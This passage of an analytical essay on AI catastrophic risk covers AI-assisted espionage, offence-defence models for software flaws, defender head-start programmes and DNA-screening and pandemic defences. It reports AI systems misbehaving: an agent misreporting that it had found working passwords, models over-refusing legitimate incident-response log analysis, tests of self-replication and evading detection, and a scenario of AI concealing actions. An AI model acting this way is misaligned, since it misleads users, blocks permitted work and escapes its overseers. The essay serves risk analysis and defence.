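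One could draw two opposing conclusions about AI from Aum's failure. The first is that a chatbot is unlikely to make the difference for someone with fewer resources, since Aum had more than almost any terrorist will ever have and still failed. The second is that AI could make the difference, since Aum lacked competent technical advice and AI is getting better at providing it. Both depend on whether the model helps an incompetent user notice mistakes.

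So far, models seem to be poor at challenging a user's plans. Testers found that Mythos 5 tended to accept the user's framing and sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A leader who tolerates no doubt and relies on a model that rarely presses its objections could fail in the way Aum did. But this is a weakness of particular models, and any later model without it will also spread in time.

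AI can also loosen some constraints besides knowledge. Anthropic's testers rated Mythos 5.1 as very strong at logistics, and one person with good software might do planning that once required several people. Fewer conspirators would mean fewer chances for someone to inform the police. Practical skill and materials are harder for AI to supply, at least until automated laboratories do more of the work. A model can help someone who already intends to cause a catastrophe, but the evidence here gives no reason to think that access creates that intent.

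### Cyberattacks short of catastrophe

Cyberattacks don't require hard-to-get physical materials, so attackers can use a more capable model almost immediately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations worldwide and had broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

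The case shows that a model available to the public in 2025 could do most of the work of a real espionage campaign, but not that it could cause a catastrophe. Espionage can do lasting damage to a company or a government without killing anyone or shutting down a service that millions depend on. The group also seems to have had the people and infrastructure to run such operations without AI, so the model probably added speed and scale more than a new ability.

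Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts because the model ran on its servers. An attacker with an open model of similar ability would avoid that supervision. Given the lags measured earlier, such models were probably available by mid-2026. The best open models can already complete attacks on small, poorly defended test networks.

Access to older models is likely to increase ordinary cybercrime, but the annual cost of cybercrime is a poor guide to the hazard of catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method that divides cyber risk into the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of the targets and the size of the loss. For example, a thousand attacks a year that cost $10 million each would cause $10 billion in damage, but the hazard of catastrophe could still be close to zero if each attack stayed within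 one organisation and its victim recovered. A much rarer attack that disabled many power networks at once for weeks would matter far more to a risk ceiling.

Past losses could still understate the risk of catastrophe. Frequent attacks might become catastrophic if cheap AI labour let one group run thousands of them at once, or if many essential systems shared the same flaw. Jackson and colleagues note that existing methods assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities and cannot represent AI systems that attack on their own. They also find that researchers have few ways to assign probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios. The evidence for a rise in costly harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of catastrophic risk.

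### Agents that act on their own

An older model might also cause harm without a user who wants a catastrophe. Someone could give an AI agent a goal, money and access to computers, and then carelessly lose control of it. A hostile operator could also release one deliberately. The small number of people who want to cause mass death is therefore less reassuring, because many more people are careless.

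Such an agent would be hard to stop if it could *self-replicate*, meaning copy itself to new computers and keep running there. The UK AI Security Institute uses controlled environments to test models on simplified versions of the necessary steps, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying time on cloud servers. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

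The institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. They were best at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. To replicate in the real world, an agent must complete every step undetected. The institute also had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. These findings cover models released up to October 2025, and frontier models have improved since.

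A model that averages 60% success across the steps of a sequence can have a much lower chance of completing all of them. If it succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time, it completes the sequence about 13% of the time. If it succeeds 95% of the time at the first two and 25% at the last two, the average is still 60%, but it completes the sequence only about 6% of the time. An agent that could keep trying would be much more dangerous. With a 6% chance each time and no penalty for failure, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Detection matters because it can stop the agent after the first few attempts.

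Diffusion removes one obstacle. The institute's tests include obtaining a model's weights, which for a closed model would mean stealing them from a well-protected company, but an agent that runs on an open model can download another copy. A hostile operator could also provide the first servers and the money, leaving the agent only the later steps, which were the weak point in 2025.

A replicating agent would still have to do something very harmful to cause a catastrophe, and an older one would face defenders with newer models. The danger also depends on what people let it control. Anthropic's main scenario for harm from misaligned AI requires a system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and conceal its actions. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from its own models through this route as very low, but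 higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. A downloaded model keeps whatever ability it has to act alone, but its operators decide whether to give it access to sensitive assets. The hazard from old models through this route could therefore grow without any improvement in the models, if more people connect them to systems where mistakes can do serious harm.

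## Can software defences overtake older attack capabilities?

The floor argument's fourth premise is that defences do not catch up with capabilities that have spread. This premise looks weakest for software, because defenders have two advantages there. They can use newer AI models than most attackers have, since the best open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by about four to seven months. Also, a flaw they repair stays repaired, even as more people get models that could have found it.

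Suppose an AI model released this year can find 100 flaws in a web browser. If the browser's developer gets the model first and repairs all 100, the model will find nothing to exploit in that code, even if everyone has a copy of it in ten years.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) draws a related distinction in a mathematical model of AI agents in the financial system. In the model, removing a weakness gives lasting protection against attackers of any ability. Detecting attacks protects only while the detection keeps pace with the attackers, so defenders must keep investing in it. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but the distinction explains why removing weaknesses could permanently lower a floor.

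A known flaw remains a danger until someone writes, tests and publishes a *patch* (a correction to the faulty code) and everyone who runs the software installs it. Some equipment will never get a patch, such as a factory controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, and many organisations lack the money, staff or permission to use the newest models.

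### When does more investment favour the defender?

The *offence-defence balance* is how much a given investment in attack achieves against a given investment in defence. People also use the term for the damage attacks do or for the incentive to attack first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours overall. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more.

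Their software model concerns *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that make equal efforts, the formula gives:

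| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days. Once each side finds over half of the flaws, further searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its line unless it is large enough. They doubt that it applies to missile defence.

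If AI tools improve for everyone, the model predicts a dangerous period followed by a safer one. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program has, so it is hard to tell how close any program is to the safer period.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. But a newer model probably finds most of what an older one can, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case where the defender's model finds everything the attacker's model finds, the attacker has no zero days, even if both models miss many flaws. There is some evidence of overlap. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an October 2026 account of a repair effort, reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in the programming language PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw.

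Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find can also help attackers, who are likely to find a flaw while the defender is still repairing it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who describes ten unrelated researchers finding the same bug within six weeks. Researchers usually give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Anand argues that this period no longer protects anyone. He adds that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes by comparing the old code with the new. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger to everyone who hasn't installed it.

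The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws but the defender repairs only half of its 90, the attacker is left with about 50 usable flaws instead of 9. In this extended model, more searching by both sides eventually favours the defender only if the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but new code can introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence would have a decisive long-run advantage if tools let defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. By then, defenders might not need better AI models than attackers have. Pilz and colleagues note that when a field nears a ceiling on performance, defenders can no longer rely on having better models, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours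 attack or defence. For example, a tool that finds every flaw in a program favours defence if the defenders can repair the program.

### Protection that does not depend on finding every flaw

An attacker may need only one flaw to get into a system, so even a small number of zero days can be dangerous. But getting in is only one step towards a catastrophe. Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which society can intervene after an AI capability has spread. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use less likely, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds.

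| Intervention | Against deceptive emails that steal data | Against attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | International agreements to bring attackers to justice |
| Defence | Train staff and warn them about suspicious messages | AI-assisted security and shared information about threats |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that thieves cannot trust what they steal | Backup systems and plans for rapid repair |

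Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and don't claim that any of them works well. In the earlier hazard formula, avoidance lowers the number of attempts per actor, while defence and remedy lower the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe. If each of the three halved the risk at its stage, the annual hazard would fall to an eighth of its original level.

Remedy is especially important for catastrophic risk, because a power cut might become a catastrophe if it lasts a month rather than an afternoon. Remedy and some forms of defence also work against attacks that exploit flaws nobody has found or equipment nobody can patch. Anthropic advises network operators to use more secure default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep thorough logs, partly because these measures do not depend on any single patch arriving in time.

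### How much does a head start help?

A developer with a powerful new model can let selected defenders use it before anyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when such a head start works. It separates sophisticated adversaries, such as governments and organised criminal groups, from ordinary defenders without early access. While the developer restricts its model, both groups look for a substitute. Adversaries can steal a model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release, but a small hospital has few of these options.

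Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant annual rate λ, so the chance that it has one after t years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively. After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Restriction gives adversaries an access advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

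Immediate release would raise both chances to 100%, an increase of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. But it would add nearly 100 points for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Commey therefore does not treat defenders' larger gain in access as a sufficient reason to release a model. Adversaries can also gain more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after one year.

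A period of exclusive access for selected defenders helps only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly. If defenders deploy protection at rate m, adversaries find substitutes at rate s and the window lasts w years, the chance of success is

$$\frac{m}{m+s}\left(1 - e^{-(m+s)w}\right)$$

At each moment t in the window, the probability density for finishing deployment is m·e^(−mt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−st). Integrating the product of these over the window gives the formula. Its first factor is the chance that defenders would win with unlimited time, and its second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

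With m = 2, defenders take six months on average, and at Commey's baseline of s = 0.95, a six-month window succeeds about 52% of the time. The table compares other rates. All the rates are illustrative, and Commey's baseline for m is 2.5.

| Deployment rate m | Substitution rate s | Six-month window | One-year window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 74% | 80% | 81% |
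| 2 | 2 | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Doubling deployment speed raises the success rate of a six-month window from 52% to 74%, while doubling the window's length raises it only to 64%. In the last row, which uses rates from one of Commey's examples, the defence almost always fails even with an unlimited window.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes constant rates, so adversaries might find a substitute on the first day. If they instead always needed exactly six months, the 50% in the third row would become 63%. It also assumes that the two sides' timing is independent, which rules out a single event that affects both, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. The model follows one typical deployment and leaves out patches that do not work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected defenders.

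Nobody has measured the rates either. As Commey notes, the lag of open-weight models does not measure s, because the date a comparable model appears can differ from the date a particular adversary can use it. The time from access to working protection is also unmeasured.

Defenders who lose this race can still deploy protection later. With m = 2 and no head start, a system stays exposed for an average of six months after attackers get the model. A six-month head start reduces that average to a little under three months, counting systems protected in time as zero. In both cases the exposure is temporary. But if a system's owner never installs a patch, m is zero and no head start helps, so these systems are more likely to produce a hazard floor.

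### What did the first programmes achieve?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first. OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, the following month. It offered verified defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and tools for finding and repairing flaws.

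Both programmes found flaws quickly. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its partners' software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

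Mozilla could repair its own product, but *open-source* software, which anyone can read and reuse, often depends on volunteer maintainers, and repairs there have lagged far behind. Anthropic scans such software and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May figures on a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) later published the November figures.

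| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those five months, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

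Anthropic lowered several totals in November after finding duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the figures for the two dates may not be exactly comparable. Some reports went to maintainers without outside review and may be wrong, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers publish without an announcement. But it counts a patch as soon as the maintainers release it, even if few users have installed it.

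The backlog would be larger if more people checked the model's findings. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which they confirmed 94%. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. In May, some maintainers had already asked the company to send reports more slowly.

According to Anthropic's May report, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. This probably understates the usual delay. Only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported by then had been patched, and the programme had run for only a few weeks, so the average could not yet include any slow repairs. The coordinated effort to deal with the PHP flaws took about two months, even with help from OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare.

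Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reports much larger numbers for Codex Security, which scans code and drafts patches. By June it had examined more than 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI said human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026), the system had automatically classified another 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not give the total number of findings alongside these counts, so the counts do not show what share developers repaired. They also do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

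Almost all of these figures come from two companies that sell the tools. In June, the security company VulnCheck independently checked Anthropic's public record. It found 27 repaired flaws listed, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories, and saw no additions for nearly three weeks. Part of the difference may be deliberate, since Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install a patch. The November version of the record lists many more flaws, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that VulnCheck had noticed was missing.

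There is independent evidence that maintainers are overloaded. In March 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, paused its programme for open-source internet software. The Hacker News reports that HackerOne blamed the growing gap between the number of flaws people find with AI and the number maintainers can fix. Maintainers also have to sort through plausible reports of flaws that do not exist.

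There is no comparable evidence on whether the programmes have reduced successful attacks. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to check reports of AI-discovered flaws and send them to the organisations that need them. The White House said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports but gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented.

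### Who was left out?

Project Glasswing's first partners build and maintain software that many other organisations use, so one partner's repair can protect millions of people who have no access to the model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations. Even 200 organisations can cover only part of the world's software, and they cannot install patches on other people's machines.

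*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that lag behind in security. It accepts that high investment by both sides may favour defence, but only if companies actually invest. Customers of Apple or Google benefit from those companies' spending, but many also run their own software, which no large company will secure for them. If attackers get better tools and an organisation spends nothing on defence, its security can only get worse.

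OpenAI has tried to reach more of these organisations. Through its Patch the Planet initiative, it pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers. More than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, had agreed to take part by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access for frontline defenders and lets security companies build its models into products for their customers. But it still warned in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (August 2026) that AI was changing security faster than most organisations could respond.

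Safeguards can also block defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. This is a single case, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how quickly a provider can lift them. But it shows that an older open model can sometimes be more useful to a defender than a newer closed one.

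### Which part of the hazard can decline?

The hazard from a fixed capability can fall close to zero in software whose developer has good tools and installs patches automatically. Browsers, phones and large cloud services come closest to this. If their developers also check every change with a newer model before release, few of the flaws that an older model could find should reach users.

This process can still work when programmers keep adding new code. Suppose they release 1,000 new flaws a year in some software, and defenders repair half of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 2,000, as in the earlier model of new dangerous capabilities. If checks before release catch 90% of new flaws, the number settles at 200. Each new generation of widely held models will still find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the exposure will recur for as long as the most advanced models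 keep improving.

Open-source software is an intermediate case. Its backlog is growing because too few people are available to review and repair code, a shortage that money and better automated repair could reduce. Billions of devices use the security library wolfSSL, in which Mythos Preview found a flaw that would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the flaw, but each device with the faulty code stays exposed until its manufacturer supplies the new version and the device installs it.

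The hazard lasts longest in equipment that nobody updates, custom software that nobody checks and organisations that never adopt the available defences. Attackers can also get in without a flaw in the code, by deceiving employees or buying stolen passwords. These weaknesses matter for a risk ceiling mainly where they affect systems that millions of people depend on, such as power stations.

Even a small risk that never declines eventually accounts for most of the cumulative risk. Suppose software accounts for the entire 0.05% annual hazard in the earlier illustration. Flaws that defenders can repair contribute 0.04%, which halves every year, and the remaining 0.01% never changes. The repairable part adds up to only 0.08% over all future time, and the persistent part reaches the same total after eight years. The 2% budget would run out after about 192 years instead of 40.

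Old equipment eventually wears out, so the persistent part of the risk would shrink if manufacturers updated the replacements for as long as anyone used them. If manufacturers stop supporting the replacements after a few years too, there will still be new targets for old attack tools.

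## Can biological defences make widespread knowledge less dangerous?

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the patch to all its customers within days, but nobody can do this for human bodies. The closest equivalent is a vaccine, which takes months to develop and manufacture. People must also agree to have it, and its protection often fades. Dangerous biological knowledge could therefore stay usable for much longer than an old method of attacking software.

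Biology also gives defenders an advantage. An attacker needs physical materials, which governments and suppliers can control. A pathogen takes days to pass from one person to the next, while malicious code can cross the world in minutes. Defenders can therefore act before an attacker gets the materials, when an outbreak begins, and while it spreads.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) offers the fullest plan for making widespread knowledge less dangerous. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. He wants to delay this, but most of his defences are meant to work after it has happened.

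### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. In *synthesis screening*, the supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks the customer before filling, delaying or refusing the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and actual biological capability. A better AI model does not remove this chokepoint, because its user still needs the physical DNA.

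Screening seems cheap relative to its benefits. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is, but free screening software has at least made the costs small.

The evidence that screening works is mixed. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's group at MIT tested whether suppliers would send it fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 did, according to results the group released in 2024. A second test, by Bruce Wittmann and others, used AI to redesign the sequences of harmful proteins. Some of the redesigned sequences evaded the screening software, though nobody showed that they would be dangerous (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). The software's makers shipped fixes before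 the study appeared in October 2025, and Wittmann's group found that the repaired tools caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to keep their function. Screening software can therefore improve quickly, but suppliers must install the updates and use them properly.

Screening also doesn't cover every supplier. In 2017, an industry consortium whose members agree to screen orders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. That estimate is old, and about 34% of suppliers are now in China, by ChinaTalk's count. In Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at a DNA company complains that suppliers who skip screening can take orders away from those who screen.

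The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. But a buyer who chose suppliers at random and could keep trying would eventually succeed, so reporting refused orders matters as much as refusing them. If each refusal gave the authorities a 50% chance of catching the buyer, the buyer's chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 44%.

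A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

### Which screening rules are binding?

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy that replaces a weaker framework from 2024 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An institution that violates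 the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's laboratory. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. But laboratories already own many older machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

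Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to change. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later president could revise the whole policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. Both bills were still pending in mid-November 2026, and they will have to start again in the new Congress if they do not pass by early January 2027.

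The European Union's plans are at an earlier stage. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and its main text, a regulation, includes new biosecurity safeguards. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in June 2026 that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet formally scrutinised this regulation. The Council did agree a position that month, but on a companion directive about modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and procurement, and a mandatory EU-wide rule.

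Britain relies on voluntary guidance that the government published in October 2024. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering legislation, possibly by amending existing laws. There was no bill at that point.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American screening rule may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without any treaty, because they want to keep their access to the American market. That incentive would be much stronger if the rule covered every sale. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive.

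### Detecting an outbreak early

If someone gets past screening and releases a pathogen, the next defence is to notice it. Doctors often recognise a new disease only after enough patients have become seriously ill, and an ordinary test finds only the pathogen it was made for. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater, air or nasal fluid. Software can then look for any sequence that becomes more common from week to week, even if nobody has seen it before.

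Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, an outbreak detected 20 days earlier is 81 times smaller when the response begins.

The best evidence comes from a known virus. Smruthi Karthikeyan and others sequenced the coronavirus in San Diego's wastewater and found new variants up to 14 days before tests of patients did. Finding an unknown virus is harder, because it makes up a minute share of the genetic material in sewage. Suppose that one fragment in 10 million comes from the virus when 1% of the population has it. A billion fragments would include about 100 from the virus. If 0.01% of the population had it, a billion fragments would include about one, so equally strong evidence would take 100 times as much sequencing. In the outbreak above, that extra sequencing would detect the virus about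 three weeks earlier.

Most public wastewater programmes still test for a chosen list of pathogens. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists its studies of untargeted sequencing in wastewater and indoor air in *Find out more*, but this work is closer to pilot projects than to a global alarm system.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Once people know that a dangerous pathogen is spreading through the air, they can protect themselves without knowing anything else about it. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator, such as an N95, cuts the amount of contaminated air its wearer inhales to a tenth, and that a full-face respirator cuts it to a fiftieth.

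Real populations get much less protection than this. In a randomised trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and others raised the share of people who wore masks properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The masks were cloth or surgical and most villagers still went without, so the trial is weak evidence about how well respirators protect workers trained to use them. It does show that a plan must estimate protection from the number of masks people wear rather than the number a government has bought.

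Governments could afford to buy reusable respirators in advance. At an assumed $50 each, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $2.5 billion. Existing government stockpiles are mostly disposable equipment for hospitals, which would not keep power stations or food warehouses running for months.

Cleaning indoor air requires less effort from individuals. Ventilation replaces the air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light disables microbes. Engineers compare these methods in air changes per hour. If an infectious person releases virus at a steady rate, the concentration in a well-mixed room is inversely proportional to the total number of air changes per hour. Adding the equivalent of ten changes an hour to a room that already has two would cut the concentration to a sixth.

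*Far-ultraviolet light*, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, can shine in occupied rooms because it barely penetrates living skin or eyes. Ewan Eadie and others tested it in 2022 in a room-sized chamber. They kept releasing bacteria into the chamber, and the lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98%. That is equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, compared with about 12 in a typical hospital isolation room.

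Trials in ordinary buildings have been less impressive. Andrew Shoubridge and others installed germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes and found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The residents could also have infected each other in places without lamps. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce some ozone, so rooms need ventilation, and nobody has decades of data on exposure. The lamps are on sale, but few buildings have them. At an assumed $1,000 per room, fitting 10 million rooms would cost $10 billion before installation and electricity.

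### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines and drugs usually arrive last, because developers must first identify the pathogen. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than 11 months later, in early December. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine. The vaccine prevented 95% of symptomatic cases in its main trial, but manufacturers then had to make billions of doses.

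Several governments and CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, aim to develop vaccines within 100 days. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that even this would be much too slow. The omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it, and a pathogen deliberately released in several places at once would be more widespread from the start.

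A *broad-spectrum drug* could be ready earlier, because it targets something that many viruses share. Pfizer's Paxlovid is a partial example. The company built on a compound it had designed against the 2003 SARS virus, and the drug cut hospital admissions and deaths by 89% in unvaccinated high-risk patients who started it within three days of first symptoms. But the trial results came out in November 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic. No existing drug works against most viruses the way a common antibiotic works against many bacteria.

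### Bringing each case below one new infection

None of these measures has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. The *reproduction number* R is the average number of people whom each case infects. If it starts at R₀, and two independent measures cut transmission by the fractions a and b, then

$$R = R_0(1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose each case infects three others. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 40% and respirators cut the remaining transmission by 45%, each case infects an average of 3 × 0.60 × 0.55, or 0.99, others. Each round of infections is then slightly smaller than the one before. The table starts with 1,000 new cases and follows the outbreak for 100 days, or 20 rounds of five days.

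| Measures | R | New cases in the 20th round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The virus runs out of people first |
| Cleaner air only | 1.8 | About 130 million |
| Respirators only | 1.65 | About 22 million |
| Both | 0.99 | About 820 |

Neither measure prevents a disaster alone, but together they keep the outbreak from growing until a vaccine is ready. This is the best answer to Esvelt's complaint that 100-day vaccines are too slow, which is true only if nothing else slows the virus.

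An R of 0.99 leaves almost no margin for error. If cleaner air cut transmission by 38% instead of 40%, R would be 1.02 and the outbreak would grow. Even at 0.99, new cases would take almost a year to halve. A third measure that halved transmission would bring R to about 0.5, and new cases would halve every five days.

The result also depends on the pathogen and on where people catch it. Against a virus with an R₀ of 6, the same two measures leave R at about 2. If both measures worked only outside the home, and half of all infections happened inside it, they would reduce R only from 3 to about 2 for a virus with an R₀ of 3.

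These measures lower the third factor in the earlier split of the hazard into capable actors, attempts per actor and the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe. Suppose there is an attempt every two years and one in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, which gives the 0.05% a year used before. If better defences contain four out of five of the outbreaks that would have become catastrophes, the hazard falls to 0.01% a year and a 2% risk budget lasts 200 years instead of 40, even though attempts are just as frequent and just as many people know how to make one.

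Visible defences might also discourage some attackers, though the calculation does not depend on this. But if diffusion made attempts five times as frequent, the hazard would return to 0.05%.

### Delay, detect, defend

Pandemic planning usually aims to limit deaths until a vaccine arrives. Esvelt wants defences that prevent nearly all infections, because he is planning for several engineered pandemics at once. He aims to eliminate the virus while keeping food, water, power, law enforcement and healthcare running. If workers in these services stay at home out of fear, the breakdown could kill more people than the disease.

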